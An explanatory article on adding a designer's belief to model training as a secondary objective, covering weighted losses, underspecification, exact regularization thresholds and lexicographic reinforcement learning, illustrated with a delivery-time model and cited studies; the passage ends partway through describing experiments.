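# Adding a Designer's Belief to Training as a Secondary Objective

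## What a secondary objective is and what it can distort

In machine learning, a secondary objective is a target that a designer adds to the main task a model is trained to do. The main task might be finding tumours in scans or answering questions. The added target expresses a belief the designer holds about that task, such as that risk rises with the size of a tumour, that some intermediate step helps, or that good answers are short. The designer intends it to matter less than the main task, and to change nothing except by helping the model learn or settling what the main task leaves undetermined. Researchers often call such a target an auxiliary loss or a regulariser. Whether it stays secondary depends on how the designer combines it with the main task and how much the main task leaves undetermined.

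### Models, losses and training steps

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. Suppose a delivery firm wants to predict how long its vans will take. A very small model for this would be

predicted minutes = a × kilometres + b × traffic lights

with two parameters, a and b. A large language model is the same sort of object with billions of parameters, and with text in place of routes.

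To train the model the firm needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are on a stock of past deliveries, the training data. Let the loss be the average squared error in minutes per kilometre. Suppose also that every past route ran through streets with exactly one light per kilometre, and that every one took three minutes per kilometre. The model's error is then a + b − 3 on each route, and the main loss is

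M(a, b) = (a + b − 3)².

Training starts from some values of a and b and improves them in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves a and b slightly in the opposite direction. Here the loss depends on a and b in the same way, so training that starts at a = 0, b = 0 raises both equally and stops at a = 1.5, b = 1.5, where the loss is zero.

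Some tasks have no correct answer to compare an attempt with, only a score for how good the attempt was. The designer then uses a reward, which training tries to increase, instead of a loss, which it tries to decrease. Developers of large models use both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how they first train a model on billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio, and then refine it. They do this partly by further training on chosen data and partly by reinforcement learning, which gives positive feedback for desirable outputs and negative feedback for undesirable ones.

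The simplest way to add a belief is to write it as a further loss S and train on a weighted sum:

L(θ) = M(θ) + λ S(θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters together and the weight λ is zero or more. The weight works as an exchange rate. With λ = 0.1, a fall of ten units in the secondary loss counts for as much as a fall of one unit in the main loss. Apart from this number the two losses enter the sum on equal terms, and a gradient step follows the sum without regard to which part of it the designer cares about more.

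### What a designer may believe

The beliefs that designers turn into losses are of at least three kinds, and they can go wrong in different ways.

Some of the beliefs that designers add to training are facts about the world. For example, the water in a bath equals what ran in minus what drained out, so a designer training a model to predict the water level can penalize it for every litre by which its predictions break this rule. Designers add physical laws to the training of larger models in the same way.

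Other beliefs are about means. A piano teacher who believes that scales lead to good playing grades the scales as well as the pieces. *Auxiliary Learning by Implicit Differentiation* (Navon, Achituve et al., 2020) gives an example from computer vision, in which a model that learns to divide an image into objects can become more accurate if it also learns to predict how far away each pixel is. The designer may have no use for the distances, but believes that learning to predict them teaches the model something that also helps it divide the image into objects.

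A designer may also believe something about what good solutions look like. For example, good directions to a stranger's house are usually short. In machine learning, the property might be brevity, honesty, or smoothness (a small change in the input makes only a small change in the output).

The law about the bath holds whatever the model does. The teacher's claim depends on the learner, and may be true of a beginner but false of a concert pianist. The remark about directions describes most good directions, but many short directions lead nowhere, and a loss that rewards shortness rewards those too.

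In *Careful with that Scalpel*, Hsieh, Thornton and colleagues (2024) instead classify secondary losses by why the designer wants them to be low. Some only guide training on the main task. The paper's example is weight decay, a penalty of half the squared length of the parameter vector, which improves performance on new data even though practitioners rarely care about the vector's final length. Others measure something valuable in itself, such as performance on a small specialised dataset, or smoothness when the designer wants a model that withstands small disturbances of its input. Navon and colleagues make a related distinction between auxiliary learning, in which only the main task counts once training is over, and multi-task learning, which aims to solve every task.

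The designer's reason for adding a secondary objective determines what counts as failure. A designer who uses weight decay only to improve the main task on new data has no reason to keep it if it makes that performance worse. A designer who values smoothness for its own sake may accept a somewhat worse main result. The slack is the amount of main-task performance the designer agrees to give up. You can't tell from the formula for S which case applies, because designers can add the same smoothness penalty for different reasons. A drop in accuracy can be a failure for a designer who hoped to improve accuracy but acceptable to one whose product has to be robust.

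### Many equally good models

The van model reached zero loss at a = 1.5, b = 1.5, but it would also have zero loss at a = 3, b = 0, or any other pair that adds up to three. Raising a and lowering b by the same amount therefore leaves the main objective unchanged. A change in the parameters that does this is called a flat direction. Suppose driving actually takes two minutes per kilometre and each light adds one minute. A ten-kilometre motorway trip without lights then takes 20 minutes, but the trained model predicts 15. If training had started at a = 2, b = 0, it would have stopped at a = 2.5, b = 0.5 and the model would have predicted 25. Both models fit the firm's records exactly as well as the correct one does.

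The cause is that the data supply one equation for two unknowns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses the same comparison for modern systems. It calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data, meaning unseen examples of the same sort as the training data. Large networks commonly have more adjustable numbers than the data can determine, so many such predictors exist, and a procedure that selects only for average performance returns an arbitrary one. The paper distinguishes this from the more familiar problem of misleading training data, which would give two identically trained models the same defect rather than different ones.

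Models that perform almost equally well on data like their training data can differ widely on other data. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a released speech-recognition model to 460 hours of audiobook recordings six times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. All six runs started from identical parameters, so the seed could affect the results only through things like the order of the examples. The share of wrongly transcribed words differed across the runs by 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobook speech, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection from a different source. The run that was best on the audiobooks was the worst on Common Voice. Part of the larger spread reflects harder recordings, though the researchers attribute most of it to the change of domain.

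Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, hold that such differences come from differences in the internal computation: two networks can give equally good answers on the training set and work them out in essentially different ways. They also explain why the choice between solutions need not be even-handed, or even favour the lower loss. In Bayesian inference, which spreads probability over all parameter settings in the light of the data, the weight of a family of similar solutions depends roughly on

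n × loss + c × log n

where n is the number of examples and c measures the complexity of the solution. The family with the smaller total gets more probability. Take a simple solution with loss 0.11 and c = 2, and a complex one with loss 0.10 and c = 5. With 1,000 examples the simple one comes out ahead although it predicts worse; with 3,000 the complex one does. Ordinary training by gradient steps is not Bayesian inference, and how closely it follows this rule is an open question. But a designer who adds no secondary objective still gets a choice among solutions, made by the starting point, the order of the data and whatever leanings the training method has.

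The main task does not always leave much room for choice. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of language models trained with different seeds. Larger models converged again late in training, while smaller ones never did, though agreement was less reliable on rare words than on common ones. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) studied models that turn broadly harmful after further training on narrow data. It varied the learning schedule to find a run that fitted one narrow dataset at least as well and behaved better elsewhere, but found no strong example. Ginjala and colleagues found that the seed had less influence, though still some, when they used 960 hours of more varied speech. A designer therefore cannot tell from the number of parameters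 alone how much the main task leaves open, and has to measure it on the system in question.

### Cost, selection and substitution

A secondary objective can distort what a model learns in three ways:

- Cost: the model does worse on the main objective.
- Selection: performance on the main objective is unchanged, but training arrives at a different model among the equally good ones.
- Substitution: the model learns the secondary target in place of the main goal, or learns a stand-in for the belief in place of the belief.

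Designers notice harm to the main objective most easily, because they already measure performance on it. Suppose the firm also asks for a = 2 and b = 2, through the secondary loss (a − 2)² + (b − 2)². The two numbers cannot both equal 2 and still add up to three. With λ = 1, training produces a = b = 5/3, and the prediction for a ten-kilometre route like those in the records rises from a correct 30 minutes to a little over 33.

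Now suppose the firm starts from the true belief that vans lose time at lights. To turn this belief into a loss, the firm needs a number, so it asks the drivers. They remember the waits as longer than they were and estimate two minutes, which makes the secondary loss (b − 2)². Both losses are zero at a = 1, b = 2, so training can satisfy both completely for any positive λ. The table compares this model with the one trained on the main loss alone and with a third that uses a wait of one minute, measured with a stopwatch.

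| Ten-kilometre trip | Actual minutes | Main loss only (a = 1.5, b = 1.5) | Drivers' figure added (a = 1, b = 2) | Measured figure added (a = 2, b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lights, as in the records | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Motorway, no lights | 20 | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| City centre, 20 lights | 40 | 45 | 50 | 40 |

Adding the drivers' figure to training does not worsen the model's fit to the firm's delivery records. However, it has selected a different model, whose errors on the motorway and in the city centre are twice as large as those of the model trained without it. There is also substitution, because the firm meant the model to learn how long the waits were and it has learned how long they felt to the drivers. The firm would find neither problem by examining every delivery in its records.

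The last column shows that selection can also be the designer's goal. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) penalised image and text classifiers, among other models, for reacting to inputs that experts had marked as irrelevant. The resulting models did much better when conditions changed between training and test.

Without any expert advice, the same kind of penalty produced several classifiers with qualitatively different decision boundaries, so a secondary loss can also help find alternative classifiers.

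A medical case shows on real data that a designer's belief can select between models without reducing accuracy. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, predicted whether patients would be alive ten years after treatment for prostate cancer. They asked five clinicians which features should only lower the chance of survival as they rise, and settled on nine, including age and tumour stage. In a model trained on 68,345 patients without this knowledge, predicted survival went up and down as the stage advanced. The researchers then trained a second model that had to respect the expected pattern. They imposed it as a hard constraint rather than a weighted loss, but the comparison is the same. Both models scored 0.77 on a standard measure, the chance that a model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died. The constrained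 model did better when there were only 100 or 200 training patients. With more patients the two performed alike, but their predictions continued to differ, by an amount that levelled off above zero.

Equal scores show that following the clinicians did not hurt performance on patients like those in the data, but they do not show that the clinicians were right about all nine features. Training on a true belief can do harm, and training on a false one can be harmless, as the van example shows. Lights do add to journey time, but training on the drivers' version of this belief made the model worse. The figure of two minutes is false, but it would do no harm to a firm that only ever delivered in streets with one light per kilometre. If the records had included some motorway trips, the main loss alone would have determined both a and b, and the false figure could have changed them only by making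 the main loss visibly worse.

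## What a small weight does to the solution

If the main loss has a single best setting, adding a secondary objective with a different optimum moves the trained model away from that setting and worsens its fit. When the weight is small, a short calculation gives the size of both effects.

### Near a single best solution

Call the best setting θ*, and let d be a small change away from it. The main loss is at the bottom of a bowl there, so it rises roughly with the square of the change:

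M(θ* + d) ≈ M(θ*) + ½ dᵀHd

H is the curvature matrix, a table of the main loss's second derivatives, which records how sharply the loss bends upwards in each direction. The secondary loss usually has its lowest point somewhere else. It therefore has a slope at θ*, and its change is proportional to d itself:

S(θ* + d) ≈ S(θ*) + gᵀd

where g is the gradient of S at θ*. The weighted sum changes by ½ dᵀHd + λgᵀd, which is smallest where its derivative, Hd + λg, equals zero. The solution therefore moves by

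d ≈ −λH⁻¹g

Substituting this d into the two approximations shows that the main loss rises by ½λ²gᵀH⁻¹g and the secondary loss falls by λgᵀH⁻¹g. Dividing λ by 10 therefore divides the rise in the main loss by 100, but divides the fall in the secondary loss by only 10. This is the best argument for small weights. Each unit of improvement in the secondary loss raises the main loss by about λ/2 units, so the first improvements barely affect the main task.

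Researchers use the same calculation, with the loss on one training example in place of S, to estimate how a trained model would change if that example counted for slightly less. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) derive the formula for a main loss with a unique minimum, and give the approximation error as proportional to the square of the weight. They also call the assumptions behind the formula unrealistic for deep learning. The main problem is that H⁻¹ exists only if the main loss curves in every direction.

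### One parameter that matters and one that does not

Hsieh and colleagues give an example with two parameters in which the main loss curves in only one direction:

M = ½a²  and  S = ½((a − 1)² + b²)

The main loss is zero whenever a = 0, whatever the value of b, so b is a flat direction. The secondary loss is lowest at a = 1, b = 0. Hsieh and colleagues show that the weighted sum is lowest at a = λ/(1 + λ), b = 0, which gives the following values.

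| λ | a | b | Main loss | Secondary loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.0909 (1/11) | 0 | 0.0041 | 0.413 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.490 |

At the main optimum with b = 0, the secondary loss is 0.5. Setting λ = 0.1 lowers it by 0.087 and raises the main loss by 0.004. The approximation, applied to a alone, predicts a fall of 0.1 and a rise of 0.005. At λ = 0.01, the approximation is nearly exact.

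The column for b does not change. The only term in the weighted sum that contains b is ½λb², which is lowest at b = 0 for every positive λ. If training starts at b = 5, the main loss alone leaves b at 5, but adding the secondary loss with a weight of one millionth makes 0 the best value. If the secondary loss contained (b − 7)² instead of b², the best value would be 7 at any positive weight.

Making λ smaller therefore limits how much the main loss rises, but the secondary loss still determines which main optimum is selected. As λ shrinks towards zero, the solution of the weighted sum approaches the main optimum with the lowest secondary loss, rather than whatever training on the main loss alone would have produced.

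This can happen even when a direction is not perfectly flat. Take a single parameter x with main loss ½hx², where h is the curvature, and secondary loss ½(x − 1)². The weighted sum is lowest at x = λ/(h + λ). With λ = 0.01, a parameter with curvature 1 moves from 0 to 0.0099, while one with curvature 0.0001 moves to 0.99, almost to the secondary target. The main loss rises by the same amount, about 0.00005, in both cases, so a designer cannot conclude from a small rise in the main loss that the model has hardly changed. A weight is small only relative to the curvature, which can vary greatly between directions in a large model.

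### A smaller weight acts more slowly

The weight does affect how long training takes to settle b. In the example of Hsieh and colleagues, the weighted sum has curvature 1 + λ in the direction of a and λ in the direction of b. Their ratio, 1 + 1/λ, is the problem's condition number. It matters because the steeper direction, a, limits the size of a training step, since too long a step overshoots in a and increases the weighted sum. With a step size of 1, each step multiplies b by 1 − λ. Bringing b from 5 to below 0.05 takes 44 steps at λ = 0.1, 459 at λ = 0.01 and about 4,600 at λ = 0.001.

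The designer therefore has to choose between a solution some way from the main optimum and a long training run. Hsieh and colleagues use this dilemma to argue for projecting the secondary gradient instead of shrinking its weight. If the designer stops training early, b may have moved only part of the way from its arbitrary starting value.

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove a general version of this for weight decay, the penalty on long parameter vectors. The main loss need not be bowl-shaped overall. When λ is small, training first follows nearly the same path as it would without the penalty, until it reaches a set of main optima. Then, after a time of order 1/λ, it drifts along that set towards shorter parameter vectors. Only the part of the secondary gradient along the flat directions drives this drift, because the main loss cancels the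 rest.

The delivery firm's model shows both phases. Suppose the firm trains on the original records, where only a + b matters, adds weight decay with λ = 0.01 and starts at a = 2, b = 0. Training quickly brings the parameters close to a = 2.5, b = 0.5, and the model predicts 25 minutes for the ten-kilometre motorway trip. The difference between a and b then shrinks slowly until both are about 1.5 and the prediction is 15 minutes. The prediction passes the true time of 20 minutes about halfway through this drift, but the main loss stays below 0.0001 throughout, so the firm could not tell from its records when to stop.

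In other cases the drift ends at the right answer. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) describes a model with three weights that learns to add three numbers from one example, 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Many sets of weights fit this example. With weight decay, the model first reaches zero loss and then moves slowly to weights of about 1, 1 and 1, which add any three numbers correctly. Weight decay favours short parameter vectors, and the shortest one that fits the example has equal weights, which are the correct weights for adding. The same preference leads to the wrong answer for the delivery firm, because a kilometre and a traffic light do not take equal time.

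Boursier and colleagues suggest that the slow phase explains grokking, in which a network fits its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time and then improves. They note that their theorem covers only the path of training and does not by itself imply improvement on new data. In experiments, the learning rate, which sets the length of each step, affects when grokking happens much more than where the parameters end up. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), the time to grokking varied sevenfold across a tenfold range of learning rates, while the length of the parameter vector at grokking stayed between 48.7 and 49.1. This is consistent with a delay that depends on the learning rate multiplied by the weight decay, so halving the weight decay should affect the delay about as much as halving the learning rate.

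Whether a tiny weight matters thus depends on how long training runs. A small enough weight makes almost no difference over any fixed number of steps, but if the weight is positive and stays fixed, long enough training lets the secondary objective determine where the solution lies along the flat directions.

### When a small weight costs nothing

So far a small weight has caused a small loss on the main task, but under some conditions it causes none. Suppose the firm can send a driver on one of three rounds. The main reward is the number of parcels delivered, and the secondary reward is the number of kilometres driven on quiet roads, which the firm believes are safer.

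| Round | Parcels | Quiet kilometres | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2 | 101 | 102 |
| B | 100 | 5 | 102.5 | 105 |
| C | 97 | 9 | 101.5 | 106 |

With λ = 0.5, the firm gets what it wanted. The secondary reward breaks the tie between A and B in favour of B, and the driver delivers all 100 parcels. With λ = 1, the firm gets C and loses three parcels. Moving from B to C gains four quiet kilometres and loses three parcels, or 4/3 kilometres per parcel. Each quiet kilometre counts for λ parcels, so C scores higher than B only if λ × 4/3 is more than 1, which means λ must be above 0.75.

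The rate of 4/3 is a Lagrange multiplier. It belongs to a selection problem: among the solutions that are best for the main objective, find the one that is best for the secondary objective. The multiplier, written μ*, is a price. It caps how much the secondary objective can improve for each unit of main performance that the designer gives up. Calling the best main loss M* and the lowest secondary loss among main optima S*, this means that for every possible θ

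S(θ) ≥ S* − μ*(M(θ) − M*)

Friedlander and Tseng (2006) prove in *Exact Regularization of Convex Programs* that a secondary objective is exact if and only if the selection problem has such a multiplier. The weighted sum then has the same solutions as the selection problem for any λ below 1/μ*. They assume that the allowed solutions form a convex set and that the losses are convex, which means that a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below the graph.

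One half of the proof takes a single line. Multiplying the inequality by λ and adding M(θ) to both sides gives

M(θ) + λS(θ) ≥ M* + λS* + (1 − λμ*)(M(θ) − M*)

When λ is below 1/μ*, the last term is positive for every θ that is not a main optimum, so every such θ has a higher weighted sum than the solution of the selection problem.

No multiplier exists when the reduction in secondary loss per unit of added main loss has no upper limit. Compare two main losses that are lowest at x = 0, each combined with the secondary loss ½(x − 1)². If the main loss is |x|, moving right from zero raises it by one unit per unit of distance and lowers the secondary loss by at most one unit. The multiplier is 1, and the solution stays at x = 0 for every λ up to 1. If the main loss is ½x², the curve is flat at x = 0. Moving to x = 0.01 raises the main loss by 0.00005 and lowers the secondary loss by about 0.01,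 a ratio of about 200 to 1. At x = 0.001 the ratio is about 2,000 to 1. The ratio grows without limit as x approaches zero, so there is no multiplier and the secondary objective is not exact at any positive weight.

When the weight is exactly at the threshold, the solution may or may not minimize the main loss, depending on the secondary loss. For example, with main loss |x| and secondary loss |x − 1|, every x between 0 and 1 minimizes the weighted sum at λ = 1, but only x = 0 minimizes the main loss. Friedlander and Tseng use essentially this example to show why the weight must stay strictly below 1/μ*.

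The next table gives the solution x for these two main losses and for a third, ¼x⁴, whose bottom is flatter still.

| λ | Main loss \|x\| | Main loss ½x² | Main loss ¼x⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.771 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.091 | 0.393 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.097 |

Friedlander and Tseng bound the distance from the weighted solution to the nearest main optimum. If the main loss grows at least like the γth power of that distance, the distance is at most of order λ to the power 1/(γ − 1), where λ is the secondary objective's weight. This bound is proportional to λ when γ = 2 but to the cube root of λ when γ = 4, so making the weight a thousand times smaller then shrinks the bound only about tenfold. *Penalty-based Methods for Simple Bilevel Optimization under Hölderian Error Bounds* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reaches a matching conclusion with the weight on the main loss instead.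 A finite weight is enough when the main loss rises in a sharp V, but under quadratic growth the required weight increases without limit as the designer asks for more accuracy.

The designer can sometimes choose between the two shapes. In the earlier delivery example, where the firm asked for a = 2 and b = 2, a squared main loss with λ = 1 raised a correct prediction of 30 minutes to over 33. If the firm measured the absolute error, |a + b − 3|, the multiplier would be 1, so the prediction for that route would stay at exactly 30 for any λ up to 1. The secondary loss would only select a = b = 1.5 from the settings that fit.

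For smooth losses without constraints, a point that minimises M can also minimise M + λS only if the gradient of S is zero there, because the gradients of M and of the sum are both zero at that point. For convex losses, this means that some setting minimises both M and S. This is why the drivers' figure of two minutes per light did not harm the firm's fit. When no setting minimises both, every positive weight raises the main loss above its minimum, if only slightly.

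### Linear programs and finite decision problems

A linear program minimises a weighted total of several quantities, subject to limits on other weighted totals, such as a budget or working hours. The allowed solutions form a region with flat sides and sharp corners. Moving away from the best corner, edge or side raises the main loss at least in proportion to the distance moved, as |x| rises when x moves away from zero. A positive safe threshold therefore always exists if the secondary objective is convex and its level sets are closed and bounded. Friedlander (2005) proves this in *Exact Regularization of Linear Programs*, using the fact that a selection problem with only linear constraints always has a multiplier.

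Many problems of choosing actions over time fit this form. Suppose an agent, such as a warehouse robot, moves among finitely many states and has finitely many actions in each. Every action earns a reward, the rewards add up, and a reward one step later counts for a fraction γ of its value now, with γ below 1. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted in the same way. These numbers cannot be negative, and for every state s′ they satisfy

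Σₐ x(s′, a) = start(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a)

where start(s′) is the probability of beginning in s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. The equation states that visits to a state come either from starting there or from arriving there. Any x that satisfies these rules corresponds to a way of behaving: in each state, the agent takes each action in proportion to its x.

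The total main reward is Σ r(s, a) x(s, a), where r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. This total and all the constraints are linear in x, so the problem is a linear program. A secondary reward q(s, a) that also adds up over time contributes the linear term λ Σ q(s, a) x(s, a). Friedlander and Tseng's version of Friedlander's theorem for linear programs applies here. Its conditions are weaker than Friedlander's condition on level sets, which a linear function does not meet, and they hold because the x(s, a) always sum to 1/(1 − γ). So every finite decision problem with additive rewards has a positive weight below which the secondary reward only breaks ties.

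Comparing the policies that take one fixed action in each state gives a rough estimate of the threshold. There are finitely many of these policies, and at least one of them is always optimal. Let Δ be the difference in main reward between the best policies and the next best, and let R be the difference between the highest and lowest secondary totals. A policy that is not best on the main reward loses at least Δ and gains at most λR, so any weight λ below Δ/R keeps the main reward at its maximum. This bound can be extremely small, because a single near-best policy is enough to make Δ small.

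Friedlander and Tseng computed thresholds for 20 linear programs derived from a standard test collection, with the sum of the absolute values of the variables as the secondary objective. The thresholds ranged from about 0.000001 to 0.99, and a weight of 0.0001 would be safe for 16 of the 20 programs. They had to solve both the main problem and the selection problem to find each threshold. For practical use, they suggest lowering the weight repeatedly and checking whether the solution stops changing. If it does, the weight is probably safe, though this is not proof.

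In *Average-Case Thresholds for Exact Regularization of Linear Programs*, Friedlander, Kubal and colleagues (2025) study the expected threshold when the main costs are random. For a cube in n dimensions with a quadratic secondary objective, this threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A weight that is safe in a small problem may therefore be too large in a bigger one of the same kind.

Exactness guarantees that the secondary objective won't worsen the main one, but not that the solution will fit the belief behind the secondary objective. Friedlander and Tseng minimised the sum of absolute values because they wanted sparse solutions, in which most variables are zero. On a random problem with 1,000 variables, this reduced the number of nonzero values from 997 to 102 without changing the value of the main objective. But in three of the 20 test problems, the solution had a smaller sum and more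 nonzero values, so a smaller sum was substituted for sparsity even though the main objective was no worse. In one of them, the sum fell from about 3,600 to 2,000 while the number of nonzero values rose from 60 to 87.

### Curved constraints and entropy

A linear main loss does not guarantee exactness if the constraints curve. Friedlander and Tseng give an example with three variables, where the main loss is x₃ and the constraints are

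x₁² ≤ x₂x₃,  x₂ ≥ 0,  x₃ ≥ 0

These constraints, which the variances x₂ and x₃ of two quantities and their covariance x₁ must satisfy, describe a cone. The lowest possible main loss is zero, and reaching it requires x₁ = 0 but leaves x₂ free. The secondary loss is |x₁ − 1| + |x₂ − 1| + |x₃|. Among the points that minimize the main loss, it is lowest at (0, 1, 0).

For any positive λ, however, the weighted sum has a single solution elsewhere:

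x₁ = λ/(2(1 + λ)),  x₂ = 1,  x₃ = x₁²

With λ = 0.1 this gives x₁ ≈ 0.045 and a main loss of about 0.002. At x₂ = 1 the boundary of the cone is the curve x₃ = x₁², so a small increase in x₁ raises the main loss only in proportion to its square, as with the main loss ½x². The secondary objective's gain per unit of main loss again has no upper limit. Friedlander and Tseng show that replacing the absolute values with squares does not help.

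The secondary objective can also cause the failure when its slope is infinite. A common example in decision problems is entropy, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices. Designers reward it to keep the agent trying different actions. Friedlander and colleagues show that entropy is never exact when the solution is a set of probabilities, because its slope grows without limit as a probability approaches zero. If one action earns 1 and another earns 0, an agent with an entropy reward of weight λ takes the worse action with probability 1/(1 + e^(1/λ)). This probability is about 12 per cent at λ = 0.5 and about one in 22,000 at λ = 0.1, and it stays above zero for any positive weight.

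### What changes in a neural network

The main loss of a neural network is not convex. Swapping two of the network's internal units, together with their connections, produces a different parameter vector that gives the same predictions. Both vectors can be optimal. If the loss were convex, the point halfway between them would then have to be optimal too, but that point, where the two units are identical, usually is not. Chen and colleagues extend their results to secondary losses that are not convex, but they still require a convex main loss. In neural networks, as Hsieh and colleagues note, the set of main optima has no clear structure, and the convergence guarantees proved for the convex case do not hold.

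The proof of safety does not use convexity, so a weight below 1/μ* would still be safe if a multiplier existed. But without convexity, the designer can no longer use the theorem to determine when one exists. The proof also applies to the lowest point of the weighted sum, while training may stop at a local minimum. The lack of convexity affects the negative result less, because if the losses are smooth, S has zero gradient wherever M and M + λS both do, whether or not the losses are convex.

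The approximation d ≈ −λH⁻¹g is difficult to apply to large networks. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that these networks have many optima and that training usually stops at parameters that are not an optimum. In such cases, according to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), the curvature matrix H often has no inverse or has directions that curve downwards. Researchers therefore replace H with an approximation that never curves downwards and add a small constant c to the curvature in every direction, which guarantees an inverse. In a flat direction, though, the predicted movement is λ/c times the slope of the secondary loss, so it depends on the researcher's choice of c.

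Some main losses have no optimum. For example, when a classifier can separate its training examples perfectly, the usual loss keeps falling as the parameters grow. Boursier and colleagues exclude this case from their theorem. With one parameter w and main loss log(1 + e^(−w)), weight decay of 0.01 stops w at about 3.4, and weight decay of 0.0001 stops it at about 7.2. As weight decay approaches zero, w grows without limit, so there is no main solution to measure the distance from.

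Because training involves random choices, even a fixed weight does not lead to a single solution. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose studying how a small change to the loss alters the range of models that training could produce. In one of their experiments, removing a single training example changed the average prediction at a test point only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. A designer who compares only average results with and without a secondary objective could miss such a change.

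## Strict order and constraints in place of a weight

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on the secondary objective can make up for a loss on the main one. A designer who does not want such trades can rank the objectives instead, optimising the main objective first and using the secondary one only to choose among the solutions that tie for best. Researchers call this approach lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters are the same.

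### Three policies and a slack

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define this choice for agents that act over time. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Let J₁(π) be the main reward it can expect to collect and J₂(π) the secondary reward. The designer sets a slack ε of zero or more, keeps every policy with

J₁(π) ≥ max J₁ − ε

and picks the one with the highest J₂. With ε = 0, only policies that are exactly optimal on the main reward remain.

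The result can differ from that of any weighted sum. Take three policies:

| Policy | Main | Secondary | Total at λ = 0.05 | Total at λ = 0.1 | Total at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 99 | 6 | 99.3 | 99.6 | 100.2 |
| C | 95 | 50 | 97.5 | 100 | 105 |

The weighted sum selects A when λ is below 0.1 and C when λ is above 0.1. B beats A only when λ exceeds 1/6, and by then C is far ahead of both, so no weight selects B. A slack of 1 does select B, because it rules out C and B has a higher secondary reward than A.

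A designer may not need B, though. An agent that randomly follows A with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.2 averages 99 on the main reward and 10 on the secondary one, which equals B on the main reward and beats it on the secondary. If B had scored 12 on the secondary reward, no mixture of A and C would have matched it, and any weight between about 0.083 and 0.105 would have selected it. More generally, in every finite decision problem of the kind described in the previous section, if policies may randomise, each average result that no other policy improves on is optimal for some pair of weights.

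Randomising solves the weighted sum's problem only if the designer cares about averages and can deploy a mixture. A hospital that can accept 99 for each patient but not 95 still needs B, because the mixture gives one patient in five 95. The weight also does not determine the mixture. At λ = 0.1, A, C and all mixtures of them total 100, and a slightly different weight gives pure A or pure C. To get the four-to-one mixture, the designer has to require a main average of at least 99, which is again a slack of 1.

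### Why the slack cannot be zero

With zero slack, the secondary objective often has no effect, because it only breaks exact ties in the main reward, and these are rare when the main reward is continuous. For example, a policy with a main reward of 99.9999 and a secondary reward of 1,000 loses to A. Exact ties do occur when the main objective is coarse, such as a count of parcels or a mark of right or wrong, or when it has flat directions, as in the van model.

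Even when two models are equally accurate, their measured accuracies will usually differ. Suppose each model answers 90 per cent of all possible questions correctly, and the designer tests each on its own sample of 1,000. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 0.95 percentage points, so the two results will differ by about one point on average. With zero slack, the designer then picks the luckier model and ignores the secondary objective. Using a hundred times as many questions would cut the typical difference to a tenth of a point, but would not remove it.

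The slack thus replaces the weight as the number the designer has to choose. It is easier to interpret because it is in the units of the main task. A designer can decide to give up one percentage point of accuracy without knowing the scale of the secondary objective. But the slack allows the full loss on the main task in return for even a tiny secondary gain. With a slack of 1, a policy that scores 99 on the main task and 0.001 on the secondary objective beats one that scores 100 and 0. With a weight of 0.1, the second policy would win, but a weight doesn't limit the total loss on the main task if the secondary gains are large enough.

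### Learning in strict order

Skalse and colleagues give an algorithm that applies the order to each decision. The agent keeps two tables, Q₁ and Q₂, which estimate the main and secondary reward it will collect from now on if it takes a given action in a given state. To choose an action, it

1. takes a random action with a small probability, so that it keeps exploring;
2. otherwise keeps the actions whose Q₁ is within a tolerance τ of the best;
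3. among those, keeps the actions whose Q₂ is within τ of the best, and picks one at random.

After each action, the agent moves both estimates towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action. For Q₂, it chooses the best next action only from those that pass the test on Q₁.

The researchers prove that in a finite problem this converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if, among other conditions, τ is above zero but smaller than the difference in value between any two actions in the same state. This must mean actions of unequal value, since the difference between tied actions is zero. The researchers call the condition quite strong, because a designer usually cannot know these differences in advance. Reducing τ towards zero during training does not fully solve this. If τ shrinks faster than the estimates settle, the measurement problem returns, and the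 agent may go on treating one of two equally good actions as inferior.

For any τ, they prove that the main reward ends up at most τ/(1 − γ) below its maximum, where γ is the discount factor. The tolerance is divided by 1 − γ because the agent can use it at every step. With τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 10, and an agent that always takes an action with reward 0 instead of one with reward 0.1 loses exactly 10, so the bound is tight.

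In their experiments, the main objective was to keep a safety cost low and the secondary objective was to perform a task. They compared three existing methods that need numerical limits with LDQN (a neural-network version of the algorithm) and two lexicographic methods that adjust the policy directly. They ran each method ten times per environment.

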